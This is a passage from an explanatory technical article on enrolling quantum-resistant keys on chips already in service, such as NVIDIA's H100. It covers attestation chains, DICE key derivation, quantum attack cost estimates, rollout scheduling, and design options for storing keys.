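# Enrolling post-quantum keys on deployed chips while their classical signatures can still be trusted

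## How a chip proves its identity and what a quantum computer breaks

Post-quantum key enrolment is a proposed way to carry the identity of a chip already in service over to quantum-resistant cryptography. Processors, network cards and security chips commonly prove their individual identities with a secret key that the manufacturer fixed in them at production. Most chips now in use have RSA or elliptic-curve keys, and a large quantum computer could forge signatures from either kind. The built-in key can't be replaced after the chip ships, but the owner can have the chip make a second, quantum-resistant key, sign it with the original key while those signatures can still be trusted, and enter the result in a dated record. The idea seems to have no founding paper. It draws on standards for device identity, the public logs that browsers rely on to check website certificates, research on changing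 cryptography in deployed systems, and similar schemes for blockchains.

Data centres use NVIDIA's H100, a processor (GPU), to train and run AI models. A company that rents an H100 usually has no physical access to it, and someone else controls the operating system of the machine it sits in. Before sending the chip sensitive data, such as medical records or an unreleased model, the company wants evidence that it is communicating with a real H100 rather than a program imitating one, and that the chip is running NVIDIA's software. The H100 provides this evidence with digital signatures.

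### Keys, signatures and certificates

A signature scheme gives its user a private key, which is kept secret and used to sign messages, and a public key, which anyone can use to check the signatures. A signature depends on the private key and the exact message, so changing one bit of the message makes the check fail. Computing the public key from the private key is quick, but the scheme's security depends on the reverse being impractical. With any published method, an ordinary computer would take far too long to compute the private key from the public key.

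According to *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), NVIDIA gives each chip a unique private key, called the device key, during manufacture. The company burns this 384-bit elliptic-curve key into fuses, which are switches in the silicon that can be set only once. It keeps the public key and destroys every other copy of the private key. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues pieced together the H100's largely undocumented security design from patents, driver code and experiments. They report that only one small security processor inside the GPU can read the fused key.

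A public key is a number, and anyone can generate one. The key is tied to NVIDIA by a certificate, a short document that states who owns the key and is signed by someone the reader already trusts. In practice the trust passes down a chain of certificates, and Gu and colleagues found five in the H100's. The first is NVIDIA's root certificate, which is signed with its own key and so proves nothing unless the reader already has a genuine copy. The next two are for the GPU model and the provisioner, the authority that gives each chip its identity. The provisioner signs the device identity certificate, which contains the public half of the key in the fuses. The device key signs the last certificate, which is for a working key that the chip uses to sign its reports.

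The middle levels let a factory certify thousands of chips without using the root key. NVIDIA's *TPM Certificates* (2026), which covers the separate security chips in its network switches, describes one common root, an intermediate authority at headquarters, and a further authority for each factory that certifies devices. Every branch still ends at NVIDIA. For the external security controllers on its boards, NVIDIA's *eRoT (External Root of Trust)* (2026) rules out attestation certificates from anyone else.

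With this chain, the chip can produce an attestation, a signed statement about its identity and the firmware it is running. The party that wants the statement, called the verifier, sends the chip a nonce (a random number of at least 128 bits). The chip copies the nonce into its report so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. The H100's report also has room for 64 measurements. A measurement is a cryptographic hash of a piece of firmware or configuration, a short value that changes completely if the input changes at all. The chip signs the report with its working key, the attestation key.

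The verifier then follows the certificates up to the root, using its own stored copy of the root certificate because a compromised driver could have supplied a false one. It asks an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates. It also checks the signature on the report and compares the measurements with an NVIDIA-signed list of approved values. These checks have no effect unless the verifier controls something worth having. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) states that a verifier that only logs attestations that nobody reads does nothing for security.

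### The chip as the one who checks

Firmware signing reverses the roles in attestation, where the chip signs and others check. Firmware is the low-level software that operates the chip, and much of the H100's firmware arrives with each new driver release. NVIDIA signs the firmware, and the chip checks the signature before running it. Starting up this way is called secure boot.

Gu and colleagues traced the boot sequence on the H100. The first code to run is the boot ROM, which can't be changed after manufacture. It checks the firmware of a security processor. On boards with an external security controller, that controller also checks this firmware. The security processor then checks the signature on a small piece of firmware for the GPU's system processor, and that piece checks the larger program that manages the GPU. Each stage runs only after the previous one has accepted it, so the later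 checks offer no protection if the first accepts firmware it should have rejected.

For that first check, a chip needs the manufacturer's public key, or a hash of it, stored where no attacker can alter it, generally in the ROM itself or in fuses. The manufacturer keeps the private key. One such key pair is usually used for a whole product line, whereas each chip has its own device key.

| Part | Where it sits | Can it change after the chip ships? |
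|---|---|---|
| Device key | Fuses | No |
| Boot ROM code | Silicon | No |
| Public key for the first firmware check | Usually boot ROM or fuses | No |
| Attestation key | The chip derives it at each full reset | Yes, when the measured firmware changes |
| Firmware | Driver package or memory on the board | Yes, under the manufacturer's signature |
| Root certificate for checking attestations | The verifier's own computer | Yes |

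Enrolment depends on the last row. Unlike the boot ROM, a verifier can start accepting a different kind of evidence about a chip, and nothing in the fuses prevents this.

### Deriving keys from a fused secret

The H100 computes its attestation key by mixing a fused secret with measurements of its firmware. The standard version of this idea is DICE, the Device Identifier Composition Engine, from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body. DICE starts from a unique device secret, a random value particular to one chip. At reset, DICE measures the first piece of firmware, combines the measurement with the secret and hands the result to that firmware. Before handing over it cuts off access to the secret and erases any traces from memory. Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) gives two formulas for the combination and leaves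 the choice to the manufacturer:

CDI = H( UDS || H(FMC) )

CDI = HMAC( UDS, H(FMC) )

UDS is the unique device secret, and FMC is the first measured code, the firmware that runs directly after DICE. H is a hash function, and the double bar means writing one value after the other. HMAC hashes a message together with a key, and it protects the secret somewhat better than the plain hash. The output is the compound device identifier, or CDI. Although it is called an identifier, the chip has to keep it secret, since anyone who obtained it could impersonate the device.

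Later layers of firmware repeat the step, as Embedded Computing Design's *DICE offers enhanced security and unique device identification* explains: each layer computes a secret for the next. If S(0) is the unique device secret and S(1) the CDI, then

S(n) = F( S(n−1), H(code n) )

where F is a one-way function, easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. Layer 3 therefore receives its own secret and cannot work back to layer 2's. The rule in Pigweed's *Open Profile for DICE* is that software which anyone can change must never reach the hardware secret at all. A layer can also feed its secret into a key generator and obtain a signing key pair. The same secret always yields the same pair, so the chip need not store it.

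If an attacker replaces the first piece of firmware with malware, the hash changes, which changes S(1) and every secret after it, so the malware cannot sign as the firmware it replaced. A legitimate security patch also gives the device new keys. This helps if the old version leaked a secret, but it is a problem for anyone who wants a key to last ten years.

The certificates have to reflect these changes, as they do on NVIDIA's ConnectX-8 network chip. According to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, the chip's certificate chain has six levels. The top three come inside the device's software image, and NVIDIA writes the fourth into protected memory at manufacture. The chip generates the last two each time it boots and holds them only in volatile memory. The fifth contains a hash of the hardware configuration and first changeable firmware, and the sixth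 contains a hash of the firmware that runs afterwards. The sixth certificate's key signs the measurements.

### What a quantum computer can compute

In 1994 Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that can compute a private key from its public key, for both RSA and elliptic curves. An RSA public key contains a number N, the product of two secret primes. The algorithm picks a number a and takes the remainders when a, a², a³ and so on are divided by N. These remainders repeat with some period r. No known method finds r on an ordinary computer in reasonable time when N has 2,048 bits. A quantum computer can put very many exponents into one superposed state and apply a Fourier transform that reveals the period. If r is even, a^(r/2) − 1 will usually have one of the two primes as a common factor with N. Ordinary arithmetic can then extract that prime and compute the private key.

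The same method breaks elliptic-curve keys. The public key is a point Q = dG on the curve, where G is a published point and the number d is the private key. The value of xG + yQ does not change when x increases by d and y decreases by 1, so finding this repetition reveals d.

A quantum computer would need only the public key to compute the private key. To imitate an H100, a forger would need neither the chip nor any of the private-key copies that NVIDIA destroyed, because the public key is in the device certificate that the GPU shows to every verifier. Someone who wanted to forge in bulk would run the same computation on NVIDIA's root key, then write certificates for accelerators that do not exist. Every check in the chain would pass, because signatures made with a recovered key are valid. The nonce would not prevent this, since it only stops the reuse of old reports and the forger would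 be signing new ones.

Hashes and symmetric keys (single secrets that both parties share) lack the algebraic structure that Shor's algorithm exploits. The general quantum attack on them is Grover's search, which finds one item among M in about √M steps. Finding a 256-bit secret still takes about 2^128 steps, which is far out of reach, and doubling the length of a shorter key restores its old security margin. The arithmetic is slightly different for collisions, which are two inputs with the same hash. Tommaso Gagliardoni concluded that SHA-384 can replace SHA-256 at the same level of security, so SHA-512 is unnecessary. He was writing in a thread that Kobeissi (2025, *Post-Quantum Cryptography*) had opened on pqc-forum, the post-quantum cryptography mailing list hosted by the US standards agency NIST. Gagliardoni added that such attacks run poorly in parallel, so it is debatable whether they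 apply in practice.

Another participant, John Jiang, asked why larger keys would not then solve the whole problem. They would not be enough for RSA and elliptic curves because the work Shor's algorithm requires grows only as a modest power of the key length. Doubling the key length makes the attacker's work only a few times harder, and it also slows the honest user.

On a chip with DICE, an attacker who used a quantum computer to compute a layer's elliptic-curve private key would still have to reverse a hash to recover the secret behind that key. The unique device secret therefore remains safe if it is long enough. The Trusted Computing Group warns that no key can be stronger than the device secret from which it derives. A 256-bit device secret leaves an ample security margin, larger than that of a 128-bit secret.

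Signature schemes that resist quantum computers already exist. ML-DSA, the US federal standard FIPS 204, depends on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. SLH-DSA, FIPS 205, relies only on hash functions, but its signatures are large. LMS also relies on hash functions and has smaller signatures, but each key can sign only a limited number of times and the signer must keep a strict count. LMS therefore suits a manufacturer signing firmware better than a chip that must answer verifiers frequently.

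Some systems have started to use ML-DSA to sign software and certificates, according to Ryan's *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026). Results from the AI company Anthropic in November 2026 included a new quantum attack on the kind of lattice that ML-DSA uses. In the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers found that the attack on ML-DSA at its actual size needs vastly more computation than earlier attacks, which were already far beyond practical reach. The panel expects the attack to improve but still recommends continuing the transition to post-quantum cryptography, because far smaller quantum computers would break the older systems. NIST (2026) also remains confident in its standards.

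Quantum computers are also no longer the only worry. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and its competitor OpenAI announced that each had separately used unreleased models to find mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell whether the signatures on chips are affected. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on 2 December US agencies described the discoveries as affecting systems in current use without posing an "immediate and widespread threat". For a chip's owner, when somebody becomes able to forge signatures matters more than which kind of machine they use, and they may keep that ability secret.

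### "Trust-Now-Forge-Later"

Until recently, most warnings about quantum computers concerned secrecy. An eavesdropper can store encrypted traffic today and read it in ten years, a threat known as "Harvest-Now-Decrypt-Later". Signatures seemed less urgent because they could be replaced when needed. In his slides for a university course, the subject of the July 2025 thread, Kobeissi took that view and called breaking signatures a "recoverable disaster".

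Ivan McLean objected that the slides assumed everything is software that somebody can update. He said that almost every commercial device relies on hardware and ROM that nobody can alter, and performs secure boot with public keys stored in ROM or fuses. Once a quantum computer can break those keys, no software update can repair the device. The worst cases are chips that cost about $20 but sit inside aircraft, weapons, satellites and industrial plant worth millions or billions.

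Mike Ounsworth, of the security company Entrust, agreed and proposed calling the problem "Trust-Now-Forge-Later". The term covers devices whose makers permanently set the trusted keys at manufacture, and devices whose update mechanism fails once signatures can be forged.

Uri Blumenthal, of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, had doubts because most readers would take "trust now" to mean authenticating a connection, and forging today's connection in ten years would be pointless. He thought firmware updates were probably the one exception, but even there, installing firmware with a forged 2025 signature on a 2035 computer did "not sound extremely plausible". Ounsworth answered with the cases of a passport with a chip and a ten-year life, customers' satellites already in orbit, and hardware security modules (sealed devices that guard an organisation's keys) on a ten-year replacement cycle. Where owners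 can update the list of trusted keys, the ability to change it is itself a weakness, so a designer may reasonably make the list permanent. Relying on updates also means assuming that every device gets its update in time.

These cases establish how long such devices stay in use, but they are weaker evidence that anyone would bother to attack one. McLean addressed that question some days later, pointing out that the keys are almost never specific to one device. A single root key may govern millions or billions of devices, so breaking it compromises them all, which makes it worth a great deal of effort to an attacker. Kobeissi conceded the point about immutable hardware and revised the slides.

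A fixed root does not have to be classical. A participant from the manufacturer Crypto4A wrote that its security modules had carried a hybrid root since the first unit seven years earlier, combining an elliptic-curve signature with HSS, a multi-level form of LMS. This helps buyers of new hardware but does nothing for chips already in racks and in orbit. McLean complained that even on new designs, ML-DSA at its highest security level is "brutal" for the tiny processors that do the first check.

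The thread dealt almost entirely with keys that devices use to check others. A chip's own device key is in a different position because it goes on signing for as long as the chip is in use, and in 2035 a forger could use it to answer a fresh nonce. Blumenthal was right, though, that a forged copy of last year's attestation, with last year's nonce, would fool nobody. The forger also could not change a statement that the real chip signed in 2026, if others have kept it along with reliable proof of its date.

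Under the proposal, the manufacturer or owner decides which chips to treat first. Each chip generates a post-quantum key pair and signs the new public key with its classical device key. It also signs with the new private key to prove that it holds that key. The manufacturer, owner or another authority checks both signatures and records them, with the date, in a registry or a transparency log, which is a public list whose operator cannot rewrite old entries without being detected. This must all happen before anyone can forge the classical signature. From then on, a verifier asks the chip to sign with the post-quantum key and looks up the dated record to learn which chip that key belongs to.

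## How long classical signatures can be relied on, and which chips to enrol first

Enrolment has to be complete before the forgery date, the date from which someone can forge the classical signatures in question. Until then the owner or manufacturer needs time to build and test the enrolment firmware, run it on every chip and publish the records. A sensible plan also includes a safety margin, because the forgery date could come earlier than expected. The schedule works if

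T(build) + T(fleet) + T(publish) + T(margin) < T(forgery)

where T(forgery) is the time left until the forgery date. The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a similar rule for encrypted data, which also counts the years for which the data must stay secret. Enrolment needs no such term, because a later forger can't undo a signature with a proven date.

A planner can estimate everything on the left-hand side, but T(forgery) is much harder to estimate. A forger could attack the manufacturer's root key instead of the device key, so the planner should set T(forgery) to the earliest date on which someone could forge a signature from any key in the certificate chain.

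### What a quantum attack would require

Qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, are error-prone. Error correction combines many physical qubits into one much more reliable logical qubit. Estimates of the resources needed for an attack usually include the number of physical qubits, logical qubits and Toffoli gates, the three-qubit operations that account for most of the running time.

In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google, gave two designs for breaking a 256-bit elliptic-curve key. One uses 1,200 logical qubits and about 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other uses 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million gates. They assumed a machine similar to Google's existing chips but much larger, with superconducting qubits that make one error per thousand operations and connect to four neighbours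 each. Such a machine would need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits. At about 15 microseconds per Toffoli gate, the attack would take 18 to 23 minutes.

The machine can do half of this work before it sees the victim's public key, which leaves 9 to 12 minutes. That speed matters for Bitcoin, where a thief must compute the private key before the network records a payment. A chip keeps the same device key for its whole working life, so a forger could use even a machine that took a month per key.

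Google's estimate is for Bitcoin's curve, but chips normally use curves standardised by NIST. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, June 2026) gives circuits that work for a 256-bit curve over any prime field. A full attack with them takes about 84 to 106 million Toffoli gates, depending on the number of qubits. This is roughly 50% more than the specialised circuits for Bitcoin's curve need.

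The H100's key is longer, at 384 bits. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Space-Efficient Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Resource Estimation*, calculated that their method needs 1,973 logical qubits for a 384-bit curve, against 1,333 for a 256-bit one. The number of gates grows roughly with the cube of the key length, so the longer key needs about 3.4 times as many. Applying that factor to Schrottenloher's counts, at Google's 15 microseconds per gate, gives a run of about 70 to 90 minutes. The machine would need perhaps 50% more physical qubits. This is a rough extrapolation, but it suggests that the longer key gives the owner little extra time, since anyone able to build the smaller machine could probably build the larger one soon after.

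Estimates of the number of physical qubits needed to break RSA with a 2,048-bit key (RSA-2048) have fallen even further. *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026) reports a drop from about a billion in 2010 to a million in 2025. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) lowers the estimate to below 100,000 by using error-correcting codes that fit more logical qubits into the same hardware.

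Other proposals change the hardware. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026), which has authors at the company Oratomic, describes a machine made of neutral atoms. In *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026), Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues designed a machine around cat qubits, superconducting circuits that strongly suppress one of the two main types of error. Most of the team works at Alice & Bob, a company that develops these qubits.

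| Hardware | Key | Physical qubits | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superconducting, Google's assumptions | 256-bit curve | Under 500,000 | 18–23 minutes |
| Neutral atoms | 256-bit curve | 26,000 | A few days |
| Cat qubits | 256-bit curve | 29,588 | 62 minutes |
| Cat qubits | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.14 days |
| Pinnacle, smallest version | RSA-2048 | Under 100,000 | One month |
| Pinnacle, larger version | RSA-2048 | 1 million | Eight hours |

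The small qubit counts depend on hardware that nobody has demonstrated. Babbush and colleagues object that Pinnacle requires each qubit to connect to ten others, and that its codes still lack efficient decoders, the programs that work out which errors have occurred. The cat-qubit design requires a qubit to go about a century between bit flips, far longer than anyone has measured. Pappalardo and colleagues estimate that if each qubit flipped once an hour, breaking RSA-2048 would take about 45,000 qubits. Google's estimate of half a million qubits is the better guide to what known engineering would require. The requirement could drop to the lower figures if the hardware for one of these designs can be built.

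The algorithms are also still improving. In 2017 the published estimate for attacking Bitcoin's curve was 230 billion Toffoli gates, according to *Quantum Horizon* (2026). By November 2026 there was a design with 39.3 million gates and 1,457 logical qubits. Starting from that design, *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (Guang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) splits the attack into 102 shorter runs of 11.9 million gates and 1,246 logical qubits each. The total computation is 8.8 times larger, but the machine has to avoid errors for a much shorter time. Part of this saving uses symmetries of Bitcoin's curve that NIST's curves lack.

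An attacker with few qubits and plenty of time could instead use the algorithm in *Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Space-Efficient Point Addition* (2026), which needs only 835 logical qubits but about two billion gates. At Google's assumed speed, this would take around eight hours, which is fast enough to attack a chip.

### The machines of late 2026

Existing quantum computers are far too small to break classical signatures. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) reports that current devices have hundreds to a few thousand physical qubits. *Quantum Horizon* lists two machines with 1,121 and 1,180 physical qubits, and experiments with up to 96 logical qubits. Google's design would need roughly 400 times as many physical qubits as the larger machine, and the neutral-atom design about 22 times as many.

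Error rates are another obstacle. Guang and colleagues multiply the number of logical qubits by the number of Toffoli gates to count the chances for error in an attack. Their starting design has 57 billion, so its error rate must be well below one in 57 billion. In November Hughes (2026), in *'A new record in quantum error correction'*, reported a record-low failure rate of 0.0005%, or one in 200,000, on Quantinuum's Helios processor. Helios has 98 qubits, according to *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers* (2026). Its failure rate is more than 100,000 times what the attack could tolerate, though the two rates may not measure quite the same thing.

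Operations between logical qubits are at an early stage too. *Entangled logical qubits on a superconducting quantum processor* (2026) describes a 120-qubit IBM chip that linked two logical qubits with a fidelity above 93% (100% is perfect). In July, IBM and the University of Chicago ran a circuit with 468 T gates, which are resource-intensive operations used to build Toffoli gates. They announced that it met the criteria for quantum advantage. *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments* (2026) recounts that researchers soon computed the exact probabilities of the circuit's results on classical computers.

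No public evidence suggests that a quantum computer will break a chip's key in 2027. Later years are harder to judge. In *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum*, Grover, Haile and colleagues (2026) built a model in which the risk to RSA passes 50% between 2029 and 2032. They chose the model's parameters themselves, and all of them have ties to a company that sells quantum-resistant products. The range is useful for testing a plan but is weak evidence about when RSA will be broken.

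### Breaks that need no quantum computer

Ordinary computers can factor small RSA keys, and the size they can factor is slowly increasing. On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu factored RSA-260, an 862-bit challenge number, breaking a record that had stood since February 2020 (Gudipati, 2026, *50286...78379 (130-digits)*). The blog post *New RSA number factored* rates a key of that size at 74 bits of security, meaning that it takes about 2^74 steps to break. RSA-2048 is usually rated at 112 bits, so the same approach would need about 2^38, or 270 billion, times as much work. The result is more worrying for old devices with 1,024-bit RSA keys, which are usually rated at 80 bits and so would take only about 64 times as much work to break as RSA-260.

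New mathematics could change these ratings abruptly. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December have always existed, but were unnoticed or at least unpublished. The two companies recommend the post-quantum standards as the remedy because those rest on different mathematics. The standards replace existing public-key methods for exchanging keys and signing, so the weaknesses are probably in those methods. RSA or elliptic curves could be affected, but this is an inference, and nothing in the companies' statement shows how much easier an attack becomes.

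The two companies have brought their own migration forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems due earlier. They have seen the results, so their haste is some evidence that the problem is serious, though both are attractive targets and might have hurried anyway.

Outsiders may learn of a break late or not at all. An intelligence agency or criminal group would lose much of the benefit by announcing it, and researchers who want to protect the public may also withhold the method. Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. A forged signature would not reveal the break either. Others might notice the large engineering project needed to build a machine with half a million qubits, but a mathematical shortcut might run on rented servers.

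Secrecy may also delay rivals only briefly. Babbush and colleagues withheld their quantum circuits to avoid helping attackers, and published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others verify that the circuits exist without seeing them. About three months later, Schrottenloher published circuits of almost the same size. Anthropic and OpenAI found their weaknesses separately, and they warn that laboratories outside the United States are doing such research too. A planner should therefore assume that forgery became possible no later than the first public report of a break, and allow for an earlier date. Verifiers will eventually have to decide what to do with records from the period before that report when forgery may already have been possible.

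### Official deadlines

Governments and companies have set dates for finishing their own migrations. These dates are a reasonable starting point for a schedule, though they are not predictions of when forgery will begin.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) maintains a set of approved algorithms called CNSA 2.0. From 1 January 2027, new purchases for national security systems must use its quantum-resistant algorithms, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). In October, NSA (2026) added that agencies must phase out by 2030 older systems that cannot support these algorithms.

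For other federal systems, Otto reports that an executive order moved the deadline from 2035 to 2030. According to Grover and colleagues, the order was issued in June 2026 and covers high-value and high-impact systems. It gives agencies until 31 December 2030 to replace the methods that establish encryption keys and until 31 December 2031 to replace digital signatures. The later date applies to attestations. Google has a 2029 target for its own systems.

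On 2 December, the NSA (2026) warned that firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust, the built-in code and keys on which a device's other checks depend, may be difficult to update during the device's life. Buyers who neglect them now may have to replace hardware later. For equipment already in service, the agency recommends taking an inventory, planning the transition and replacing equipment where necessary. Its press release does not mention enrolling new device keys. Enrolment could let an owner keep relying on a chip's identity while waiting for a replacement, but it would not strengthen the chip's firmware check.

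R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) criticises the word "immediate" in the NSA's headline, since the recommended steps take months or years. Some also have to happen in order. An organisation can't issue new certificates, for example, until it has set up the authorities that sign them. Enrolment also has to follow an order, so T(build) has to include the time to set up the authority and the record system as well as the firmware. Certification may add to T(build). By September only 16 post-quantum implementations had passed validation under FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic modules, so an owner whose customers insist on validated code has a limited choice.

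### A schedule for 400,000 accelerators

Suppose a cloud company has 400,000 accelerators and can take 2,000 of them out of service on each maintenance night. Trying each chip once would take 200 nights. If 5% of attempts fail because a machine crashes or a connection drops, the company enrols 1,900 chips a night and needs 211 nights. Those nights would take about ten months at five a week, or about two years at two a week.

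Suppose also that building the firmware takes nine months from 1 January 2027 and publishing the records takes one month. The whole job would then take about 20 months at five nights a week, or 34 months at two. The company first plans on the assumption that signatures can be forged from the end of 2031, the federal deadline for signatures, and then tests the plan against a date two years earlier.

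| Maintenance nights per week | Time to spare if forgery starts at the end of 2031 | Time to spare if it starts at the end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Five | 40 months | 16 months |
| Two | 26 months | 2 months |

If the company wants a safety margin of at least a year, every case meets this except the one with two nights a week and the earlier date. In that case, the company can recover the margin by adding nights or taking more chips out of service at once, but both reduce available computing time. Either change will be much easier to arrange in 2027 than after a worrying announcement in 2029.

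The company should also publish each night's records straight away. If forgery became possible in mid-2028, nine months into the rollout, a company working five nights a week would have enrolled about 370,000 chips. Nearly all of them would have a dated record if it had published nightly, but none would if it had planned to publish everything in one batch at the end.

These averages leave out chips that are in storage, under repair or held by customers who refuse the downtime. A few thousand of them could delay completion by a year. The company can enrol spares before storing them and repaired chips before they go back into service. If a chip is not available for enrolment until after the forgery date, its classical signature alone will no longer prove which chip it is.

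### Which chips to enrol first

The order of enrolment matters most if the forgery date arrives before the rollout is finished. A practical rule is to start with chips that will stay in service well past the earliest plausible forgery date and whose attestations protect something valuable. Chips that the owner can rarely reach should come earlier, and key type can be used to rank otherwise similar chips.

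Remaining service life is the first criterion for choosing which chips to enrol, because a chip that retires in 2028 may never need its new key, while one that will work until 2034 probably will. An owner who takes 2029 as the earliest plausible date for forged classical signatures can leave the chip retiring in 2028 until last, or skip it if maintenance time runs short.

The value of an attestation depends on what a verifier does with it. If a hospital releases patient records to any accelerator that passes the check, a forgery exposes those records. An identical accelerator can wait if it is in its owner's locked building and nobody acts on its attestations. At one hour per key, a single quantum computer would need about 46 years to break 400,000 device keys, so its operator would probably target the most valuable chips or the manufacturer's keys. At 1,900 a night, the company could enrol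 50,000 valuable chips in the first 27 nights. Before starting on them, it should test the firmware on a small group of less important chips, because a fault could put thousands of accelerators out of action.

A chip may need to move up this order if its owner can rarely access it. A data-centre chip that misses its turn can be enrolled the following week, but a controller in a factory that shuts down once a year may have only two or three chances before 2030, and the owner should use the first.

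Key type is a weaker guide to which chips to enrol first. The cat-qubit machine would take about an hour to break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key and about three days to break an RSA-2048 key, but it would be almost the same size for both. Elliptic-curve signatures might therefore become forgeable slightly sooner. A mathematical attack could reverse the order, and until Anthropic and OpenAI name the affected algorithms, owners have little reason to favour one type over the other. Devices with 1,024-bit RSA keys are the exception and should be enrolled early. A well-funded attacker may already be able to forge their signatures.

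## Generating and storing a post-quantum key on a chip built without one

Ordinary firmware can do the arithmetic to make a post-quantum key, so a chip doesn't need new circuits for that. It is harder for the chip to keep the key secret for the rest of its life and preserve it through every firmware update. How well a chip can do both depends on hardware that its designers chose years ago.

### Which chips qualify

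To generate and store its own post-quantum key, a chip needs updatable firmware, a source of secret randomness, enough memory, protected storage and a lock on its unique device secret. Some designs can work without one or two of these.

Enrolling a post-quantum key requires changing the firmware that can use the classical device key, because that key has to sign the new one. Only the manufacturer can sign changes to this firmware, so an owner generally can't enrol a chip without the manufacturer's help. If all of this firmware is in boot ROM, the chip can't make a new key, although a security chip beside it might hold one.

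The new key starts from 32 secret bytes, which can come from a random number generator or from the fused device secret. Pigweed requires a device secret of at least 256 bits, distilled from at least 512 bits of raw randomness. If the generator is faulty, an attacker might guess its output, and nobody could detect the weakness from one public key. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the specification of an open-source security block for data-centre chips, includes start-up tests for its random number generator. By default, one of these tests fails if a wire carries the same bit 41 times in a row. Enrolment firmware could run similar tests before it makes a key.

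Some small processors have too little memory for post-quantum signing. Signing with ML-DSA at its highest security level takes about 79 KB of working memory, or about 12 KB with a memory-saving method, according to Reddy, Wing and colleagues (2026) in *Adapting Constrained Devices for Post-Quantum Cryptography*. The program also takes up space. Pigweed suggests reserving about 8 KB of ROM for the DICE steps, not counting cryptographic routines.

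Protected storage means memory that keeps its contents without power and only the security firmware can read. A chip without it can encrypt the 32 bytes under a key derived from its device secret and store the result in ordinary flash memory. Alternatively, it can store nothing and derive the bytes again at each boot.

Both alternatives depend on the lock, which must cut off access to the device secret early in each boot, as DICE does. Otherwise an attacker who found a bug in any later program could compute every key derived from the secret. Pigweed accepts existing hardware with such a lock, even if that hardware was not designed for DICE.

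### Four places to keep the key

The designs differ mainly in which firmware can obtain the secret, and this also determines what happens to the key when the firmware changes.

| Design | What the chip stores for the key | After an ordinary firmware update |
|---|---|---|
| A: random key in storage that any signed firmware can read | A 32-byte seed | Same key, if the update preserves the storage |
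| B: key sealed to the firmware's signer | An encrypted seed, or nothing | Same key, if the signer is the same |
| C: key derived from the exact firmware | Nothing | New key |
| D: key inside a hardware block or security chip | A secret that firmware can't read | Same key |

Design A is the simplest. The enrolment firmware requests 32 random bytes, saves them as a seed, computes the public key from them and has it signed with the classical device key. When a verifier requests an attestation, the firmware reads the seed, recomputes the private key, signs the report and erases its working copy of the key. The key survives updates as long as every later release reads the seed from the same place.

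The weakness of A is that every release the manufacturer has signed can read the seed. If the chip accepts old firmware, an attacker can install a release with a known vulnerability and copy the seed. The owner also has to decide whether to keep a backup of the seed. Reddy and colleagues recommend that devices support seed backups in case hardware fails. But when a key identifies one chip, a usable copy elsewhere would let another device impersonate that chip. Without a backup, a chip that loses its seed after the forgery date has no trustworthy key left to enrol again with.

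Design B avoids most of this trouble by encrypting the seed so that only the same chip can open it, running firmware from the same signer. Pigweed calls the secret behind this encryption the sealing CDI. In simplified form, the chip computes it at boot as

CDI(seal) = KDF( UDS, H( authority || mode || hidden ) )

KDF is a key derivation function, which turns one secret into others that reveal nothing about it. The authority value is a hash of the public key, or list of keys, that the chip uses to check firmware. The mode records whether the chip is running normally, in recovery or with debugging enabled. The hidden value is optional, and the manufacturer can change it to retire a key. The formula doesn't include the code, so the secret stays the same after a security patch from the same manufacturer and can still unlock the seed. Enabling debugging changes the secret, which keeps the seed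 locked.

The owner can keep copies of the encrypted seed on an ordinary disk, since another chip can't decrypt them. Alternatively, the firmware could derive the seed from the sealing secret, so there would be no stored seed to lose. The new key would then depend entirely on the fused secret, and anyone who copied that secret at the factory could compute the key. With a random seed, they would also need a copy of the encrypted seed.

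If the manufacturer later moves to a firmware signing key that was not on the original list, the authority value changes and the old seed becomes unreadable. To keep the seed, the chip would have to open it under the old value and seal it again under the new one. Old firmware is also a problem, because it has the same signer as new firmware and can open the same seed.

Caliptra handles old firmware with a ladder of keys. Each release has a security version number, which the manufacturer raises after fixing a serious flaw. The chip derives version 5's key by applying a one-way function to version 6's key. Version 6 can therefore open data sealed under version 5 and reseal it under its own key, but version 5 can't compute version 6's key. This protects a long-lived seed only if no copy sealed under version 5 survives. An attacker who has kept one and can still boot version 5 would recover the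 same seed, so blocking old firmware from booting is still necessary.

A chip already in service may have no sealing secret, but its firmware can create one if the hardware has lockable storage. The first firmware to run reads a stored random secret, computes the sealing secret from it and locks the storage until the next reset. Pigweed warns that this needs a robust firmware check, because changing the early firmware doesn't change the secret. Option B is still the best choice for most chips that have such a lock, since the key survives updates and debugging firmware can't access it.

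Design C derives the seed from a secret that also depends on the exact code and configuration:

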